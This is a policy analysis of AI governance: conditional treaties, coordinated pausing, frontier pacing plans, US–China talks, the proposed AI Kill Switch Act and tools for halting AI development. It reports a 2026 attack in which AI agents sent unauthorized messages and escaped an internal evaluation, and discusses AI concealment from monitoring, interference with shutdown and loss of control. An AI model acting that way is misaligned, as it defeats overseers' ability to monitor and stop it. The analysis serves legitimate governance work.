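The treaty has still had some effect. Between the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea announced a nuclear test. But until the treaty is in force, members cannot demand an inspection on another country's territory, which is its strongest means of checking whether a suspected test took place.

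The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has the opposite fault. Its threshold for taking effect was low enough to meet without any nuclear-armed country, so it binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons.

A threshold based on shares avoids some of these faults, because small countries can neither block the agreement nor bring it into force by themselves. It can still give one party a great deal of power. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the remaining industrialized countries accounted for about 64 per cent of the group's emissions. Russia's share was 17 per cent, so without Russia the total fell short of the required 55 per cent. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

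A sensible rule for AI would either name only the few countries or developers whose absence would defeat the purpose, or require signatories that together control most of the computing power used to train frontier models.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme of this kind for companies in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which GovAI published. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
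2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, if one developer finds something alarming in its own model, its competitors have to stop too. The developer therefore has less reason to hide the finding. But a false alarm at one developer also stops the others. If five developers each test one harmless model, and the test wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless models, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one false alarm stops all five. Confirming each alarm with a second test would therefore matter even more than it does for a single developer.

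Alaga and Schuett describe four ways developers could pause: voluntarily under public pressure, by agreement with each other, by agreeing to accept the findings of one shared auditor, or because the law requires it. They consider competition law a serious obstacle, and the law firm Holland & Knight has since explained why in *AI Pacing Agreements*. An American court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. If the court found that restriction was the agreement's only purpose, the agreement would be illegal in itself, and good safety reasons would probably not be a defense.

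Holland & Knight suggest that companies would be legally safer promising to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. That would solve the legal problem by removing the promise that makes the pledge reciprocal, but it would also leave each company with no assurance that its rivals will stop.

A legal duty to pause avoids most of this difficulty, because each company obeys the state instead of an agreement with its competitors. Legislators could also exempt certain agreements from competition law. Critics believe the companies are forming a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, telling the companies to stop pretending that they need antitrust law suspended. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that new rules would burden small companies more than established ones.

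Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that agree to slow down can also save money and keep out newcomers. That is a good reason to limit any exemption to published triggers and to let a public body, not the companies, decide when work resumes, but it does not show that a pause would be useless.

### A conditional treaty

In 2024 Otto Barten, director of the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* magazine. Its members, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes would judge when that point had come. Barten expected that once the most powerful countries had joined, they would want to check on each other and prevent anyone else from building AI that might escape human control.

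The proposal fits the combined design well, but it leaves the hardest decision, whether the trigger has been met, to institutes that belong to the governments concerned. An institute that declared it met would be stopping its own country's companies. European finance ministers were in a similar position when they had to punish each other's deficits, and they backed down.

A later version, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), relies less on a single decisive judgement. It recommends a compute threshold above which developers would need close oversight, with audits of their models, security and management. An international network of safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Oversight would begin before anyone had proved a model dangerous, which would give the institutes time to practise. But they would need authority that the British institute, for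 example, does not have.

### Amodei's plan and OpenAI's matching pledge

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that developers slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Two developments had persuaded him: AI's growing part in building its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

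1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) points out that this step binds only the company that promises it, while the other two steps also bind its competitors. Evaluators are useful even if only one company admits them, but a company that slows down alone may mostly help its rivals.

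Holland & Knight explain that companies could agree to checkpoints, under which a developer whose model shows a certain capability must obtain certain safety certificates before going further. Companies might also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged the legal problem with such agreements, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's essay as a request for an antitrust waiver. The New Indian Express counts four levels of cooperation with China in the essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

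In November, Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His proposals include a limit on how quickly AI can build its own successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes the essay at length, he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

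A law of this kind would solve the assurance problem among American companies, since it would bind them all on the same day. A company acting alone can risk only a smaller commitment. If task length doubles every four months, a rival that keeps working would increase its task length by about 27 per cent during a six-week delay, and by 41 to 68 per cent during a delay of 60 to 90 days.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised on the day of the first essay that his company would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not endorse the whole plan. Still, Anthropic's example brought a similar promise from its main competitor within hours, without a contract or a threshold.

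OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

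In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. That gap matters because an outsider might first learn of a warning sign, such as the agents' unauthorized messages before the July attack, from staff discussions. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI itself admitted in a footnote that METR's task would be narrower than METR had proposed.

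OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and it expects to deepen the access over time. Apollo Research also won the right to explain publicly what limits it works under, so outsiders can at least judge how much weight to give its findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme as voluntary but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that Anthropic has not fully kept the promise either.

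Neither company's promise depended on the other's, so each remained bound even if the other fell short. A strictly reciprocal pledge would have given each company a reason to insist that the other keep its promise in full, but it might also have given both an excuse to admit nobody.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China said the next round would be in November. On 10 November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing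 advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions guardrails without explaining what they would require. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global AI rules the same day. These accounts cover only the leaders' meeting, so it is unclear whether the promised November round of expert talks took place separately.

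Nothing announced so far obliges either country to slow down. The incident channel is modestly reciprocal, since each government has a reason to give warnings if it expects to receive them. According to the technology analyst Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, each country would still have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. In December the United States still had no federal law requiring such reports.

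A speed limit would be much harder to agree on than a channel, partly because it would favour whoever is ahead. If the United States and China grow at the same capped rate, the American lead lasts. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

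The KU Leuven preprint describes a case called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops racing if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if it has fewer chips. A conditional pledge gives the leader some protection, because the leader does not pause until the laggard has signed, but the laggard can still sign and then cheat.

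### Can anyone verify the condition?

The New Indian Express makes the best case that nobody can verify a limit on AI development. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where other countries could detect an explosion, but not underground tests, which they could not reliably detect. Amodei's model for a limit on the speed of AI development is SALT, the American–Soviet arms talks that limited missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

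Honest parties will abandon a pledge if they suspect enough cheating. Suppose all five developers in the example have signed, and one of them suspects that a single rival is secretly carrying on. If the suspicion is correct, the suspicious developer gets 6 by keeping its promise and 7 by secretly breaking it. If everyone else is honest, it gets 12 by keeping its promise and 11 by breaking it. It should therefore keep its promise as long as it puts the chance of a cheat below 50 per cent. Imperfect verification can be enough if it keeps suspicion below that level, though real parties may demand far more assurance when national security is at stake.

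Negotiators can also follow the example of the 1963 test ban and start with what people can check. Evaluators inside a company can see whether a new model is doing research during its waiting period, which satellites cannot detect. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published its progress in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed it as a way to pace development. That would give developers a common measure, but each company would calculate its own score, and perplexity does not capture what a model learns in later training. Rival governments will not let each other's inspectors work inside their companies, so a verifiable limit between them depends on technical tools that are still under development.

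### "Only if others do" as an excuse

A politician who opposes any restraint can avoid ever acting by saying he would accept it if China did. When Russia left the test-ban treaty, it cited the United States' failure to ratify, although the United States had not ratified at any point in the 23 years since Russia did. Companies can likewise wait for each other or for the government.

An offer to act if rivals do differs from an excuse in that it is written down. The text names the other parties, sets out what everyone must do, and takes effect automatically once they accept. Someone who says "only if China does" but won't sign a document that binds only if China signs must have another objection. That objection may be a good one, for instance that China would cheat, but then people can discuss it directly.

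Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. That reason would not apply if those states paused too, but his other reasons, such as the benefits of AI, still would. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, he has made a conditional offer that others can take up, and if he would not, China is not the main obstacle to a pause.

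Governments can also leave the condition off measures that are worth taking alone, since only the halt needs to wait for a rival to sign. A duty to report AI incidents, for example, protects Americans whether or not China has one, and the incident channel cannot work without that duty.

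## Powers and tools built in advance and held in reserve

A government that requires developers to report incidents also has to act on the reports. When a model meets the condition in an if-then rule, someone has to notice, and someone needs the authority to respond and a tested way to do it. A standby capacity is a power or tool that a government builds and tests in advance, then holds wholly or partly in reserve until an emergency. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that works on national security, recommends three capacities that match these needs fairly closely: awareness of emerging risks, policymaking that can adapt quickly, and readiness for incidents.

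Readiness has received the least attention. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have worked extensively on preventing loss of control but very little on how to respond once an AI system is operating outside human control.

### Noticing the emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose AI speeds up its own research tenfold. Some employees are alarmed, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper proposes inexpensive remedies. A government agency would interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month, and staff a hotline with people trained to recognize an AI emergency. Inspectors would also work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.

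Interviews alone might not have revealed the agents' unauthorized messages before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet understood what the messages meant. An inspector who could read the logs would have had a better chance of finding them.

Officials who hear of a problem then have to judge how serious it is. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. *The Loss of Control Playbook* adds that policymakers have no shared working definition of "loss of control", although California's SB 53, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the European code of practice all refer to it.

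The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of five warning levels. Level 0 is normal operation. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same problem. The attack on Hugging Face started in a test and ended in a real company's systems, so officials could have argued for level 1 or level 2. A scale like this needs a rule for classifying tests that affect real systems.

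Standing evaluation bodies could settle some of these arguments, but Wasil and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers gave such bodies access to internal models only voluntarily. Little had changed in the United States two years later. According to Rep. Lieu's office, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to volunteer for tests of their models' cyber capabilities, with access up to 30 days before wider release. A model can do damage inside its developer's network long before that 30-day window begins.

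### The first 48 hours

Wasil and colleagues think that within 48 hours of detecting an AI system that is rapidly improving itself, the government should halt the system's development, secure its weights, and bring together experts in AI and national security. They recommend written plans with agreed triggers, regular drills, and a permanent unit that forecasts dangerous capabilities and coordinates government departments.

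Little can be done about some emergencies once they happen. In another scenario, a foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, probably with an insider's help. Shutting down the original model would not affect the copy, so preparation has to focus almost entirely on preventing the theft.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if rogue agents were responsible, because the agents had already spread so far. The participants wanted quick ways to analyse the attack, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan written before the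 crisis.

The exercise is weak evidence about how a real attack would go, because its designers decided how far the agents had spread. It is better evidence about what officials would lack, such as a fast way to find out who attacked. A committee needs one if it may have to choose between confronting China and switching off data centres.

China has started to write down its plans for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities class AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A national standards committee released a draft guide to emergencies in generative AI services by December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. Finalizing the guide took about nine months, and only practice would show whether companies can follow it.

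The American government has improvised with existing powers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had similar capabilities. So officials can hold back a model without a new law. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous experiment inside an American company.

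### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a power designed for the purpose. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. The act would cover companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions every year.

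Each company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop its system from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. It would also have to report any "covered incident", which can take four forms:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
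- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

If the department decided that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to take any of the four shutdown steps, in proportion to the danger. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance.

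| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Department issues rules that require the ability to shut down | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| Department publishes voluntary standards for shutting systems down | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company asks the department to reconsider an order | 48 hours after the order |
| Department replies | 5 days; silence counts as a refusal |
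| Company asks a federal appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order |

The order stays in force while the department reconsiders it. Breaking the law could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company that earns the minimum $500 million a year from its system would lose that amount in 25 days.

The bill would let the department act before a catastrophe, because concealment and resistance to shutdown count as incidents even if nobody gets hurt. The department could also choose a mild measure, and the bill asks it to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. These are good features, but the timing is odd, because Wasil and colleagues want the government to respond within 48 hours of detecting an emergency, while a company could wait 15 days before telling anyone. The ability to switch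 off a company's own service also doesn't help with a model whose weights are already public.

The sponsors had written the bill before the July attack became public. A draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The attack gave them an occasion to introduce a proposal they already had, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

This may explain why the bill fits the attack poorly. Its definition of a covered incident excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit. Broadband Breakfast also points out that the bill covers systems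 that companies offer to others. OpenAI had not released the model involved, so the model had also earned nothing in the previous year.

On the most natural reading, the bill would probably not have covered the attack. The attack was over before OpenAI disclosed it, and the public disclosure came well within 15 days, so even if the bill had applied, its main use would have been to make OpenAI stop similar tests afterwards. The bill would fix much of this if it ended the testing exclusion as soon as a system leaves its test environment and also covered models that a company uses only internally.

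### Tools for halting AI development

An order to one company does little about a danger that many developers in several countries could create. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the tools governments would need for a wider halt. Its three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Most of the tools act on computing power, because advanced AI chips are easier to find and count than ideas.

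They grade 35 tools by technological readiness.

| Readiness | Number of tools | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High: no technological hurdles | 15 | Tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres; mandatory reports on capabilities |
| Medium: significant work before real use | 12 | Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres; protecting model weights |
| Low: not even a working prototype | 8 | Chips that verify their own location; AI systems that audit developers |

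A high grade means only that the technology exists. Governments know how to carry out inspections, but no country has agreed to let a rival inspect its data centres. Even a few low grades matter, because most of the plans for halting AI that Barnett and colleagues examined depend on at least some of the tools with low grades.

Other sources suggest a rough order for how long each kind of preparation takes, though the grades do not translate into years. Rules and documents take months, judging by the Chinese guide and the 90-day deadline in the Kill Switch Act, although agencies often miss such deadlines. Bostrom estimates that a surveillance system good enough to stop any individual would take "many years". Chips with built-in controls probably fall somewhere between, since somebody has to design and manufacture them, then wait for them to replace the old ones.

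Chip tracking gets harder the longer authorities wait to start. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If authorities began tracking every new chip at the start of that period, untracked chips would provide 10 per cent of the computing power at the end. If they began a year later, the share would be about 32 per cent. These figures assume that the old chips stay in use and that nobody traces past sales, although Barnett and colleagues also want governments to trace those sales.

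A simpler proposal is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories make them, and a rival could easily check from satellite images or electricity use whether a factory had closed. But the moratorium would be very costly, and it would leave every existing chip running.

Whether an emergency shutdown works depends mostly on where the system is running. Operators can turn off a few known data centres, but if a rogue AI has copied itself onto thousands of personal computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure that anyone could stop it. They suggest investigating measures such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. These measures could themselves do terrible damage, which is a good reason to work on preventing the spread. For example, cloud companies, banks and online job sites could check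 that their customers are human.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", which they said the world lacks. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures on their statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories are mainly concerned with AI that automates AI research. They argue that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down.

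The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* emphasizes that the letter calls for the ability to slow down, not for a pause. People can support having that ability even if they disagree about whether to use it, which probably helped the letter attract so many signatures from people whose employers profit from moving quickly.

The letter is short, however, and leaves open which tools to build, who would control them and what would justify their use. Governments could respond by funding verification research for years without deciding any of these things. Barnett and colleagues' list is a better guide to the engineering, but it also mostly leaves open who would control the tools.

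### Laws drafted in advance

Legislators can prepare legal authority in advance by passing a law whose powers stay dormant until a stated condition is met, or by keeping a finished draft ready for the next policy window. Both shorten the build time, *B*. A dormant law also shortens the delay before a decision, *D*, because legislators don't have to vote on it during the crisis.

England's first national COVID-19 lockdown, in 2020, relied on powers in a public health act of 1984, which Parliament had updated in 2008. British officials had also already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. They adapted it for COVID-19, and Parliament passed it as the Coronavirus Act in six days, from 19 to 25 March.

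Introducing the new act quickly led to mistakes in enforcement. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under it and found that every one was wrong. Police had used a power over potentially infectious people against people they had no reason to think were infectious. The officers were not ready to apply the act, even though its draft had been prepared in advance.

American legislators have already drafted many AI proposals. The American Leadership in AI Act, introduced in April 2026, combines more than 20 of them, and Lieu is writing another bill on testing and audits. These drafts help only if their sponsors can agree on one, and the dispute over state laws shows that they haven't done so.

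A failed bill can also serve as a draft for a later one. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes how Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, proposed a bill requiring large developers to have safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. Fiefia then won a state senate seat, so he can introduce it again in 2027. A federal law that overrides state rules could still leave it without effect.

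### Turnkey totalitarianism

The wrong people could also use a power held in reserve. Bostrom raises this objection to his own suggestion that states might build intensive surveillance in advance and leave it mostly unused. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there if a worse government took over. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one is risky even if nobody intends to abuse it.

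One of his replies is to require permission from several independent parties before the system could operate, and to show each official only the information they need. Suppose there are seven parties, each with a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse and a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified use. If all seven must agree, abuse would be almost impossible, but only 48 per cent of justified uses would be approved. If any four are enough, 99.7 per cent of justified uses would be approved, and an attempted abuse would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of approval.

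These figures are attractive because they assume the key-holders decide independently. A president who appoints all seven, or a frightened public that threatens any who refuse, could sway them together. In the worst case, the chance of abuse would return to 10 per cent. Bostrom thinks clever cryptography might make such a system both effective and hard to subvert, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this. Cryptography that requires all seven permissions would still not keep the key-holders independent.

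His other reply is that a careful project begun in a calm period might forestall a more dangerous one begun in a panic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a crisis, and that a crash surveillance programme would then have a 15 per cent chance of leading to tyranny. The total risk of tyranny is 3 per cent. If a careful system carries a 2 per cent risk of its own but cuts the risk in a crisis from 15 to 5 per cent, the total is again about 3 per cent, so the careful project gains nothing. It would do better if a crisis were more likely or if it cut the risk in a crisis further.

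American history gives some reason to doubt that it would. In 1978, after revelations that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights leaders and protesters, Congress set up a special court to approve intelligence surveillance. The system was fairly careful and was built in peacetime. Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court's approval. The Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks.

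The older law still did some good, because it gave critics a standard for condemning the secret programme when newspapers exposed it in 2005. But it did not satisfy officials who believed they needed more than it allowed. A system built calmly in advance keeps officials from building another in a panic only if it is strong enough to deal with the crisis, and a system that strong is more dangerous to keep in reserve.

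Tools for halting AI are less threatening than cameras in homes, since most of them monitor chips and data centres. But Barnett and colleagues' list also includes tracking where important researchers are, monitoring their computers and restricting sales of powerful home computers. They concede that such measures would greatly expand government authority but argue, much like Bostrom, that acting late would require even more intrusion. A government could also use a shutdown power to punish an AI company for political reasons. Under the Kill Switch Act, one department decides whether to order a shutdown, while Anthropic's draft bill would require the department to persuade a judge first, which is slower but protects better against abuse.

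### How unused capacity decays

Funding for preparedness tends to shrink when no emergency occurs. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million for emergency preparedness in 2002. By 2020 the annual grant had fallen to $675 million, about half the earlier sum after inflation. Funding for a similar hospital programme fell from about $515 million in 2004 to about $275 million. In March 2020, Congress approved $8.3 billion in its first emergency law on COVID-19, more than 12 times the health departments' annual grant.

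From 2006, California spent more than $200 million on a reserve that included three mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million protective masks. In 2011, during a budget crisis, the state stopped paying to maintain it, which saved at most $5.8 million a year. When COVID-19 arrived, California still had about 21 million of the masks, but they had expired.

AI governance capacity would probably decay faster than a stockpile of masks, because the models it is built for keep changing. Evaluators may learn almost nothing about the models of 2026 from a test designed for those of 2024. Staff who understand frontier models may also leave, since they can earn far more at the companies they oversee.

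### Drills, everyday use, expiry dates and oversight

Regular drills are the usual way to keep reserve powers and tools from decaying. Suppose a response depends on five components, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of failing unnoticed. After four years without a test, the chance that all five still work is only 36 per cent. If a yearly drill finds and repairs every fault, the chance never falls below 77 per cent.

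The hard part of running drills is fixing the problems they reveal. In 2019 the American government ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic starting in China and killing 586,000 Americans. It revealed too little funding, shortages of equipment and confusion over which agency was in charge. Most of these problems remained when a real pandemic began a few months later. Drills also do nothing to prevent abuse, and practice can make a team more efficient at carrying out a bad order.

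Everyday use keeps a capacity working at lower cost. When a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in July 2014, Nigerian officials used the emergency centre and trained staff from their polio campaign. The outbreak ended after 20 cases and eight deaths. Evaluators can similarly test every new AI model and investigate minor incidents to build the skills and contacts they would need for a major one. AI companies already suspend suspicious accounts, which uses some of the systems and procedures they would need for a shutdown.

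The danger of surveillance powers is that agencies will use them routinely. American intelligence agencies used the Patriot Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, until a leak in 2013 led Congress to stop them. A special court had repeatedly approved the collection in secret. An independent board found no case in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation.

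An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a power, but they often renew it. Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. Most of Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years as planned, when the emergency had faded and ministers had little reason to want it. An expiry date can also make an unused power weaken faster, because skilled people avoid an agency that may soon close, and companies may delay compliance, hoping the law will lapse.

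An expiry date therefore works better on each use of a power than on the institution that holds it. The Kill Switch Act does not limit how long an order may last. Congress could make every order lapse after 30 days unless a court renews it, and still keep the staff, reporting system and drills in place.

Independent overseers can address both abuse and decay if they check readiness as well as legality. Each year, an inspector general could check whether anyone had misused the shutdown power and whether it would work if needed immediately. Overseers also need public reports and their own sources of information, so that they don't hear almost entirely from the government, as the surveillance court did.

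These remedies suit some capacities much better than others. Incident reporting and model testing are useful every week and hard to turn against the public. A shutdown power is more dangerous, but staff can rehearse it on a test system, and a court can limit each order. Mass surveillance is the hardest case, because fully testing whether it would catch a determined individual requires watching ordinary people.
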